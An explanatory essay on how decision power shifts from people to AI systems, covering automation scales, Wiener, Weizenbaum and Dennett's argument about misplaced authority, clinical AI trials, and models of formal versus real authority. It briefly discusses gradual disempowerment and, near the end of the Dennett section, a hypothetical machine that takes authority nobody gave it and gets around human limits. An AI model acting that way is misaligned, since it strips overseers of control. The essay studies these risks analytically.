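# Human control over how much power is delegated to AI systems, and the risk of dependence

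## What is handed over when a task goes to a machine

Delegation means having another person or a machine do a task or make a decision on one's behalf. People have long delegated to machines (a thermostat decides when the boiler runs), but artificial intelligence has greatly widened what they can delegate. AI systems read medical scans, screen job applications and write software, and systems called agents carry out long chains of steps with little supervision. Each handover moves work from a person to a machine. It can also move power, because the machine's output begins to determine what happens, and the people who used to decide may later find it hard to take the job back.

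*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) is a Google DeepMind proposal for how AI agents should hand work to one another and to people. It counts a handover as delegation only if responsibility and authority are transferred with the work, so that somebody is accountable for the result. Splitting a job into pieces does not meet this definition on its own.

Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads scans and blood results and suggests a likely diagnosis. At first, a doctor makes the decision. A year later, the system's diagnosis goes into the record and starts the treatment unless a doctor overrules it within the hour. Later still, the system decides alone, and no doctor looks at the case. The software and its error rate could be the same throughout, but the hospital hands over more of the decision at each stage.

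### The task, the method and the goal

A job has parts that people can hand to a machine separately. One is carrying out the task, such as measuring a shadow on a scan or typing up the result. Another is choosing how to do it, which for a diagnosis includes deciding which tests to order and how much weight to give each. A third is choosing the goal. A radiology department may want to miss as few cancers as possible or to spare healthy patients needless biopsies, but it cannot fully achieve both.

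How much control a person hands over to a system depends partly on how they word the request. A doctor who asks it to "measure this nodule" hands over very little, while one who asks it to "find out what is wrong with this patient" also leaves it to break down the job and choose the method. Goals are easier to hand over by accident. Suppose the supplier's default settings fix how suspicious a shadow must look before the system reports it. This threshold sets the balance between missed cancers and needless biopsies, which the department was supposed to decide, even though it looks like a technical detail of method.

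*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats control as the ability to set goals and reliably reach them, and arranges goals in a hierarchy where lower-level goals serve higher-level ones. The border between method and goal is blurred because a goal at one level can be a method at the level above. Confirming pneumonia, for example, is a goal for the laboratory and a method for the ward. A person can therefore lose control over lower-level goals and keep it over higher ones, so a doctor who no longer picks the tests may still decide, with the patient, what the treatment is meant to achieve. This holds only while the lower-level choices serve the higher goal, which the paper lists among the conditions of being in control at all.

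### Authority, autonomy and capability

Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overrule a decision. The doctor has it as long as the hospital's rules let them reject any diagnosis the system offers. Effective authority is actual influence over the outcome. If the doctor has sixty results to clear before lunch and lets every one of them through, most of the effective authority has gone to the system. A heavier workload can therefore shift power without any change to the rules. Economists have a formal model of how one party can hold formal authority while another holds effective authority.

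The autonomy of a system is how much it does without a person directing or approving its steps. It varies independently of capability, which is how well the system can do the job, though people often confuse the two. A hospital might own a system that outperforms all its radiologists and still allow it only to make suggestions. The same hospital might let a crude rule run unattended at night, discharging any patient whose blood marker falls below a fixed number. The rule is much less capable than the radiology system but has much more autonomy, and it is probably the more worrying of the two.

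Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility separately from autonomy, and use it to mean whether a task's effects can be undone. A drafted email can still be corrected, but a sent email, a financial trade or a deleted database cannot be undone. Reversibility can also mean that people can in practice take back the authority they delegated, without losing more than they would accept, and this sense matters more for questions of power. A hospital's doctors might be able to correct any of an AI system's diagnoses the next morning, yet the hospital could still be unable to resume diagnosis itself because it no longer employs enough people who can read a scan.

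### Ten levels, and what a single scale misses

The best-known scale of automation comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could remotely operate vehicles and mechanical arms on the sea floor. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot could do the work alone, so it was practical to add some computer help and leave the planning to a person. With one experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the operator could take over from the computer just by pulling on the control stick. But by then the stick and the arm might be in different positions, and the operator had to deal with the mismatch before continuing.

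The scale has ten levels. In the wording that later became standard they run roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
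| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The hospital starts at level 4, moves to level 6, and ends somewhere between 7 and 10, depending on what the doctors are told. The step from 5 to 6 may be the largest on the scale, although it looks small, because it changes what happens when a doctor does nothing. If a doctor is too busy to respond, the treatment does not start at level 5 but does at level 6.

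A single number still doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. The hospital might automate the gathering of scans and records completely, automate most of the analysis, keep the choice at level 4 and leave the acting to nurses. Another hospital might let doctors do all the thinking and have a programmed pump deliver the drug. Both could be called "half automated", though their machines do different parts of the work. The paper also stresses that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so a designer has to look at the job that remains.

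Some experimental evidence supports the split. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which thirty people ran a simulated control task while a computer took over different parts of it. Automation helped them most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while everything worked. When the automation failed, people recovered worse if the computer had been doing that part. An overall score for "amount of automation" would not have revealed this tradeoff.

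It is uncertain how well such results apply to real systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a fellow researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), agreed that models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex real systems, and that the field should move away from constrained artificial settings. A simulated task with thirty participants is one of those settings. The four functions are probably more reliable for describing a handover than for predicting its effects.

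Both schemes are incomplete even as descriptions. They begin after someone has set the goal, so they leave out the supplier's default setting that quietly determines how many cancers to miss. Their levels also record only what the design permits. A doctor who studies each suggestion before approving it is therefore at the same level as one who clicks "approve" sixty times in a row, even though the machine is effectively making the decisions in the second case.

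### An old worry

The fear of handing too much to machines is older than the computer. In June 1863, The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in which the English writer Samuel Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that people were breeding by keeping the useful ones. He wrote that humans were giving machines ever more "self-regulating, self-acting power" and spending more of their own lives tending them. He predicted that machines would end up in charge and treat humans kindly, as humans treat horses and dogs.

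Butler's letter is half joking in tone, but it ends with a real argument. Butler called for the destruction of every machine and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. The argument applies even to machines that cannot think. Its weakness is that people can be unable to give something up without being ruled by it, as with farming. Butler even conceded that the machines depended just as much on people, who repaired them and built new ones.

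Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can lose control of machines because machines act too quickly. Within a limited range, machines act much faster than people, so people may understand how a machine reached its result only long after it has finished, when criticism is too late to prevent anything. A switch doesn't solve this, because people must also know when to use it. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles may be sound but the patient falls over because they can't sense where their limbs are. In another example, a factory owner sets the machinery for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

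Wiener's evidence was modest. After ten to twenty hours of learning, checkers (draughts) programs could beat the person who had programmed them, and chess programs played like fair amateurs. But Wiener's argument did not depend on machines being intelligent, since a machine can outdo people at a task without exceeding their intelligence. Wiener thought intelligent machines would make matters worse, because people want both intelligence and obedience from machines, as owners did from slaves, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Wiener pictured a Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman and in practice directing the master's actions, even though the master held formal authority.

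Wiener also saw that people could lose control over the choice of goal. Since nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. If people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they need to be quite sure beforehand that it has the right purpose.

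Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a celebrated checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he argued that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, only what people put into it comes out. He said that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel favoured delegation, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he wrote of problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines".

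The reply does not refute most of Wiener's argument, which depends on machines acting quickly and people understanding them too late. The bottle factory has no will of its own. Samuel's account is also harder to apply to a system that has learned from examples. In the hospital, no programmer wrote the rule that the software uses to tell a tumour from a scar. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to the good that computers had done. That seems fair for the machines of 1981, but people had not yet given them much to decide.

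Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised an objection that would apply even if the machines worked well. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum (1976) distinguished deciding, a calculation that can eventually be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgment and draws on non-mathematical things such as emotion. He argued that important choices should stay with people because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, wrote a hostile review that took this to mean computers would never be very intelligent. Weizenbaum (1976) denied it in *A Response to John McCarthy*, quoting the book's statement that there was "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer might reach. He argued that a computer gets its knowledge of the world differently from a person, so its intelligence, however great, must remain alien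 to some human affairs.

The test case was psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects, and that the culture's view of human beings would suffer too. This is partly a prediction about patients, and Weizenbaum's reply to McCarthy supports it with no measurements, only a comparison with surgeons who come to see everyone as something to cut and sew. But unlike Wiener's argument, Weizenbaum's can't be answered by showing that the machine performs better. A hospital could show that its system diagnoses more accurately than any doctor and still have to justify to Weizenbaum letting it choose when to stop treating a dying patient.

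### Three questions about delegation

Control over delegation is the ability to decide which powers to give an AI system, see how the system uses them, and limit or withdraw them. In the hospital, the board, the doctors, the supplier or an insurer might have this control, or the system might gradually go from suggesting to deciding without anybody having chosen that. Across a society, many small shifts of this kind from human to machine decisions could add up to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence without any sudden takeover by machines.

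Delegation can also affect the people who delegate. Reliance, meaning the use of a system's output, can be well or badly judged. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without adequate checking. Reliance becomes dependence when withdrawing the system would cause serious loss because no adequate alternative remains. This can happen through deskilling, in which people lose an ability through lack of practice. It can also happen when people never acquire the skill, as might be the case for a trainee who has never read a scan without seeing the machine's answer. Finding out whether people have the skill requires measuring their unassisted performance, meaning how well they do without the machine.

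Much of the public argument about human and machine intelligence concerns superintelligence, a machine intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all fields. Wiener thought machines could escape effective human control well before reaching that level, and Chin and colleagues think present-day AI could. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the danger lies in giving machines authority they are not fit for. Delegation also makes human and machine intelligence harder to compare. If the hospital's system beats its doctors ten years after they stopped reading scans, part of the gap may come from the machine's improvement and part from the doctors' decline, and the score alone does not show how much each contributed.

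## Daniel Dennett's argument that the danger is misplaced authority

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who wrote mostly about consciousness and evolution. In 2015 he published a short essay on the website Edge, *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* The essay is about the supposed moment when AI overtakes its makers in intelligence and takes over the world. Dennett thought this story had spread as urban legends do, because it was faintly plausible and enjoyably frightening. He thought a more immediate danger was that people were about to give up control of their own affairs to machines that can't think, "prematurely putting civilization on auto-pilot".

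The essay is informal, but its argument has a clear structure.

1. Each handover of a mental task makes sense when people consider it by itself. The machine is faster or more reliable, so refusing it looks foolish.
2. People credit machines that perform well with more understanding than the machines have. They then ask too much of them and trust the results when they shouldn't.
3. People lose skills that they don't use, and those who depend on a machine risk becoming helpless if it stops.
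4. So people give machines authority far beyond the machines' competence, and find it harder and harder to manage without them.
5. None of this requires a machine more intelligent than people.

The first three steps are premises, and the other two are meant to follow from them. Premise 1 explains why nobody stops the process, and premise 2 explains why it goes too far. Premise 3 adds a different kind of harm, dependence. Dennett's example is the Internet, which he thought people needed so badly that the panic after a crash could destroy society in a few days. The Internet doesn't decide anything, so this is dependence without misplaced authority, and a society could suffer from either one alone.

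Dennett saw nothing wrong with delegating "the drudgery of thought" to machines, as long as people did not delude themselves about the machines and somehow kept their own cognitive skills from wasting away. Premises 2 and 3 are his reasons for doubting that people will meet these conditions.

### Competence without comprehension

Dennett set out a broader theory behind the argument in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. The book distinguishes competence, the ability to do something well, from comprehension, the understanding of what one is doing and why. Dennett argued that in nature competence came before comprehension, although people tend to assume that comprehension produces competence. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound, and natural selection produced termites without understanding anything. Machines can also be competent without comprehension.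 An automatic lift, for example, does the job of the human operator it replaced without understanding what a lift is for. In Dennett's view, comprehension comes in degrees and is itself built out of many competences.

This helps to explain why premise 2 might be true. In people, competence is a fairly good sign of comprehension. A doctor who can recognise a rare disease can usually also explain the diagnosis, handle a similar case and notice when something about the patient doesn't fit. People may naturally expect the same of a machine that recognises the disease, even though it may lack those other abilities.

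The essay ends by warning of machines that are "basically clueless in almost all regards", while the book warns about people who overestimate how much their tools comprehend. The later warning is better because people can overestimate clever machines too. In the book, Dennett also wanted makers to disclose the known gaps in their systems, much as drug companies disclose side effects, and he wanted strict legal liability to give users a reason to be sceptical.

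### The doctor who defies the machine

The Edge essay describes delegation as a staircase, with pocket calculators, train timetables on a phone and satellite navigation near the bottom and medical diagnosis much higher up. Dennett asked whether patients would want their doctor to overrule the machine's verdict when choosing a life-saving treatment. His example was IBM's Watson, a question-answering system then famous for winning a television quiz. He thought doctors would have a moral duty to use Watson if it turned out to diagnose better than human experts, whether or not it could really think. A doctor who defied it would be "asking for a malpractice suit".

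He also wrote that some diagnostic systems were already provably more reliable than any human diagnostician, which went well beyond the evidence of 2015. The evidence is now much stronger. In October 2026 *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, proposing diagnoses, choosing tests, challenging assumptions and weighing costs. Yildirim (2026), in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good*, reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist doctors with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%.

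As a rough calculation, suppose the doctor's mistakes and the machine's are unrelated. At those rates, the machine would be right and the doctor wrong on about 53% of the hard cases (0.83 × 0.64), and the doctor would be right and the machine wrong on only about 6% (0.17 × 0.36). A doctor who overruled the machine at every disagreement would therefore lose about nine correct diagnoses for each one gained. On the emergency cases, they would lose four or five. If doctor and machine tend to fail on the same patients, as seems likely, the ratio is even worse. Overruling makes sense only for a doctor who has some way to tell which of the machine's answers are wrong.

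The law is less settled than Dennett expected. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) explains that negligence means departing from customary care, and that using AI is not yet customary. Doctors may be liable for disregarding available information if they reject a correct AI recommendation, or for the misdiagnosis if they follow an incorrect one.

A Swedish breast screening trial, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious spots for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI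 found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise the rate of false alarms. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, it also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Still, this is the kind of handover premise 1 describes. The AI had real authority because it determined how much human attention each scan got, but at least one radiologist read every scan.

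An older trial of doctors working with AI had less encouraging results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave fifty doctors difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading language model, as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference too small to count as an improvement. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own.

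| What the study measured | Doctors without AI | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, very hard cases (Microsoft) | 36% | 83% | – |
| Correct diagnoses, typical emergency cases (Microsoft) | 47% | 80% | – |
| Diagnostic reasoning score (GPT-4 trial) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Share of cancers found (MASAI) | 73.8% | – | 80.5% |

The rows measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. GPT-4 is also long out of date. But better models don't automatically solve the problem in the third row, because an accurate model may add little if its users can't tell when to believe it. The problem doesn't occur with every task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it on open-ended questions about managing a patient's care.

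### What simulated cases leave out

Microsoft's test is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because the system starts with a short description of the patient and has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. But the patient exists only as a case record. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench* that one program answers questions from this record, making up a realistic result if the record doesn't contain the test, and another grades the final diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, the doctors questioned the first program by text chat, so they could not see or examine anybody.

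The earlier version also notes that none of the patients in the journal's cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often the system finds disease where there is none. This matters a great deal for delegation, because many people who see a doctor have nothing seriously wrong. A system excellent at recognising rare diseases might send some of them for frightening or risky tests, and a high score on the hard cases would not show this. The test put a price on each investigation but did not count the patient's discomfort, the danger of a procedure or the wait for a result.

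The comparison with doctors also favored the machine. The 21 doctors in the earlier version were all generalists, who might normally refer such difficult patients to a specialist. Yildirim reports that the researchers expect a smaller gap against specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that a correct diagnosis in a simulation does not establish that patients would get better treatment or recover more often. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with the system while doctors assess them independently.

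So the study is good evidence that the system can diagnose a patient who is known to be ill and whose history someone has already recorded. Dennett's doctor was choosing a treatment, which requires more than that.

### Crediting machines with understanding

Dennett's example for premise 2 was ELIZA, a program that Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what a person typed and using simple rules to turn the person's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Dennett concluded from such reactions that people always tend to "over-endow" useful machines with understanding.

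Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that modern language models make it stronger, because people are used to fluent, relevant language coming from someone who understands it. Knowing that the speaker is a computer may not be enough to prevent the impression that it understands. They add that describing a machine in mental terms could still be justified in some cases, but that each description needs its own evidence.

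Dennett argued that treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, which he called taking the intentional stance, is often the best way to predict what it will do. Many people do this with a chess program. If the stance is legitimate whenever it predicts well, then over-attribution must mean expecting a machine to succeed where it will fail, not simply using mental words about it. Premise 2 is then a claim about people's predictions, and researchers can test it without first settling whether machines understand anything.

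The medical evidence supports part of this claim. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, with far more errors than a real product would make, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary clinics. But the experiment does show that experts can follow bad advice about something they know well.

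But it isn't clear that these radiologists thought the machine understood mammograms. In another experiment that Sánchez covers, researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy about equally in both cases. And when ten British breast-screening readers worked with AI prompts, they found only 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 71% without the prompts. To make this mistake, they only had to look less carefully at scans the AI hadn't marked. Misplaced trust seems to require much less than Dennett supposed, since people could have no illusions about a machine's mind and still rely on it too much. This makes his first condition harder to meet.

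People can also trust machines too little. One suggested explanation for the GPT-4 result is that doctors dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, although the trial did not test this. Dennett's "always" is therefore too strong. A safer claim is that people are bad at judging the limits of a machine's competence, and that fluent or reliable machines probably lead them to trust too much.

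### Use it or lose it

Dennett supported premise 3 with a proverb. The premise now has some direct evidence, including a study of Polish doctors whose unaided detection of bowel growths fell after they began using AI. The skills that matter for his argument are those people need to notice that a machine has gone wrong and to carry on if it stops. The premise can't mean that every lost skill is a harm, since Dennett himself said that people would be fools to do large calculations with pencil and paper.

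Dennett's second condition, that people keep their skills, conflicts with his argument about the defiant doctor. Suppose the hospital's doctors accept their moral duty and follow the machine whenever it is more reliable. They will then rarely reach a diagnosis independently, and when they do, it won't affect the patient's treatment. After some years they may no longer be able to tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. By doing what Dennett thought they should do for each patient, they would have broken one of his conditions for harmless delegation. The hospital could set aside some cases for practice, but if the machine really is better, some patients would get a worse diagnosis so that later patients are safer. The essay says that people must "somehow" keep their skills, but doesn't explain how.

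### What is misplaced if the machine is better

The argument has a more basic tension. Dennett held that the danger is machines with authority beyond their competence. But his most vivid example of people giving way to machines is medical diagnosis, where he held that doctors should defer to a machine that is provably better than they are. Such a machine's authority over diagnosis would not exceed its competence, so the doctors seem to be right to defer to it.

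The argument can still hold if the system is given authority over more than it has been tested on. Suppose the hospital's system has outscored doctors on difficult adult cases, and the hospital puts it in charge of "diagnosis", which also includes children, people with two illnesses at once and people with nothing wrong. A year later, its diagnoses start treatment automatically, so it is in effect choosing treatments too. The original test is still valid, but it covers a shrinking share of the system's decisions.

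Sánchez recounts how hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. The program only issued warnings, so its formal authority was small. But the case shows that premise 1 overstates how sensible people's decisions to delegate are. Some handovers don't make sense even locally, and only seem to because no one has measured the results.

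Authority can also extend beyond what people can check. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, but a doctor checking a diagnosis written in confident prose has to redo most of the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended reasoning, though no trial has tested the idea. Sometimes users can't see the fault at all. Doctors saw the sepsis alerts one patient at a time, so they could tell very little about how often the program was wrong overall.

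Another case in the same review is a program that selected patients for extra care. Its designers used past medical spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money goes to Black patients than to equally sick white patients, so the program passed over many Black patients who needed help. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted spending accurately, and a more capable one would have predicted it even better and repeated the same injustice, because its designers had given it a bad goal. The staff who used its scores had no way to see that the goal was bad.

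A hospital can run more trials to test a machine on a wider range of cases, but checking individual answers is likely to get harder as the machine becomes better than the doctors checking it. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and no doctor can pick out the other five, the doctor's veto is of little use. The hospital might still learn the overall error rate from biopsies or from how patients fare later. But for a decision such as when to stop treating a dying patient, there may never be a result that shows whether the choice was right.

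One could object that the repaired argument asks too much. Hospitals routinely let doctors treat kinds of patients that no examiner tested them on, because they expect a good doctor's skill to carry over. The same expectation may become reasonable for AI systems as they become more general. MAI-DxO scored almost as well on the emergency cases as on the rare and difficult ones, which is some evidence that its skill carries over. Dennett's distinction suggests a partial answer. We know from long experience which abilities tend to go together in people, but someone has to find out which go together in a new kind of machine. That is a reason to extend authority as the evidence comes in rather than withhold it forever.

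The best AI systems are no longer "clueless". They outscore generalist doctors on difficult diagnoses and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. But Dennett's argument does not depend on machines being clueless. People extend a machine's authority in steps that each seem too small to need a new test. Because the machine has done well so far, they assume it will do well at the next thing, and because they practise less, they become worse at noticing if it doesn't. Eventually it has authority over matters where nobody has tested its competence or nobody can check its decisions. This could happen with a machine much less intelligent than people or much more intelligent.

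Even in this form, the argument makes a machine's fitness for authority depend only on its competence. Weizenbaum would have kept certain choices with people no matter how well the machine performed, but Dennett gives no reason in his essay to do that.

### Whether one danger distracts from the other

Dennett also claimed that alarm about superintelligence distracts people from the danger he described. He gave no evidence for this, but it could be true, since governments and researchers have limited time and money. Even so, it would not show that the fear of superintelligence is mistaken, because both dangers can be real. The comparison with an urban legend doesn't show this either, and at most explains why the idea is popular.

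In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of the distraction claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines about AI, some of which presented it as a catastrophic risk. Those headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which concerned them more to begin with. This counts against Dennett as far as public opinion goes. The experiments did not measure how legislators or funders use their time, where a distraction would probably do the most damage.

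The two fears can also both lead people to ask who checks an AI system's decisions. Microsoft announced its diagnostic results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The word "superintelligence" might distract a reader from asking who will check the diagnoses, as Dennett feared, but it might equally well prompt them to ask. Limits on what AI systems may decide, and ways of taking decisions back from them, would be useful whether the systems are mediocre or brilliant.

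However, Dennett's argument addresses only authority that people give away, while many people who worry about superintelligence fear a machine that takes authority nobody gave it. Careful delegation would help against such a machine only if the machine could not get around the limits people set.

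## What it means to control how much is delegated

People can limit what a machine decides only if somebody has the power to set and enforce the limits. This control over delegation is different from control over individual decisions. At the stage where the hospital lets the system's diagnosis stand unless a doctor overrules it within the hour, the doctor has some control over the diagnoses and can reject any of them, but can't change the rule that silence counts as approval. The board controls the delegation because it can change that rule, even if its members never open a patient's file.

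### The right to take a decision back

This control can be understood as a right. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) groups 47 ethical principles for AI, drawn from six sets, under five headings. Under the heading of autonomy, it proposes a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. They can give up a decision for a strong enough reason, such as a machine's better results, but they must in principle be able to override any delegation, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot and fly the plane.

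The decide-to-delegate model rules out very little, because people may delegate almost anything as long as they chose to and can later change their decision. A hospital could satisfy the model while letting an AI system decide when to stop treating a dying patient, a choice that Weizenbaum wanted to keep with people. One of the six sources, a House of Lords committee report, was stricter and held that AI should never have the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

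Floridi and Cowls add the stricter condition that people need to know how the AI would act in their place before deciding whether to delegate to it. A board that has never asked how the system performs on children has not made an informed decision to let it diagnose them, even if the contract covers children's diagnoses.

The weak point is the phrase "in principle", because a right to override gives people control only if they can use it. The pilot can take back the plane because the cockpit has a switch and the pilot knows how to fly. The doctor with sixty results to clear before lunch also has a right to override, but it gives much less control because there is little time to use it.

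### How authority moves while the rules stay the same

Economists had already studied this gap in companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority from effective authority, which they called real authority. They pointed out that shareholders have limited control over boards, and that top executives often approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny.

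In their model, a supervisor and a subordinate have to choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would be so bad for each of them that neither will pick at random. Both investigate, and the supervisor has probability E of learning what every project is worth, while the subordinate has probability e. An informed supervisor chooses the project they like best. An uninformed supervisor accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because on average that is better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they choose no project. The subordinate therefore makes the decision in effect if only the subordinate is informed, which has probability (1 − E) × e.

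The doctor can be treated as the supervisor and the diagnostic system as the subordinate, with e = 1 if the system always has an answer. On a quiet ward, the doctor might have time to reach an independent view in 80% of cases, so the system in effect decides the other 20%. If the hospital then gives the doctor many more patients, and the doctor reaches an independent view in only 20% of cases, the system's share rises to 80%, even though the doctor can still overrule every diagnosis and nobody has changed the software.

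| Chance the doctor is informed (E) | Chance the system has an answer (e) | Doctor decides | System in effect decides | Nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% |

How much the supervisor loses from the shift depends on how closely the two parties' aims agree. Aghion and Tirole measure this agreement with a number α, the fraction of the best possible result that the supervisor can expect when the subordinate's preferred option is chosen. Ignoring the effort of investigating, the supervisor's expected result is E + (1 − E)eα. If e = 1 and α = 0.95, the fall in E from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers that result only from 0.99 to 0.96. If α = 0.5, it falls from 0.90 to 0.60. In both cases, the subordinate gains effective control of another 60% of the decisions. A hospital pleased with its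 results could therefore have lost as much effective authority as one in trouble.

The model also gives a reason to expect the shift. A supervisor's gain from becoming informed is proportional to 1 − αe. With α = 0.9, this factor falls from 0.55 to 0.10 as the subordinate goes from being informed half the time to being informed always. Checking takes effort, so a sensible supervisor does less of it as the subordinate improves. A better system can therefore acquire more authority even if the doctor is neither lazy nor overworked.

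The model fits people better than software in one respect. Human subordinates put in less effort when they expect their supervisor to overrule them, which gives companies a reason to hand over the formal right to decide as well. This reason is much weaker for machines, because a diagnostic program doesn't perform worse when doctors reject its answers. Holding e fixed is therefore a reasonable simplification here.

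The model also overstates how well supervisors perform, because an informed supervisor in it knows everything and is never wrong. Real doctors can form a confident opinion that is mistaken or that the machine's suggestion has already shaped. The 80% on the quiet ward is therefore an upper limit, and experiments are needed to find out how closely people examine what they approve.

### Whether a machine can serve people who aren't deciding

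A system that decides 80% of cases may still decide them as the doctors would wish. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that people can control a machine without directing each of its acts. "Meaningful human control" was a slogan from the debate about autonomous weapons, and many governments supported it before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. The two philosophers thought that putting a person "in the loop" was not enough, since that person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

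The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. It also applies to situations the system hasn't faced, so a good record isn't enough to show that the system meets it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but people found that it was relying on the snow in most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a hospital's system might detect pneumonia by recognising the portable scanner used for the sickest patients. It could be very accurate until the hospital started using that scanner for everyone.

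The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is outside meaningful human control because no single person meets both parts of the condition. The same could easily happen in a hospital if the supplier knows that a system is unreliable for children but the chief physician, who answers for its use, does not.

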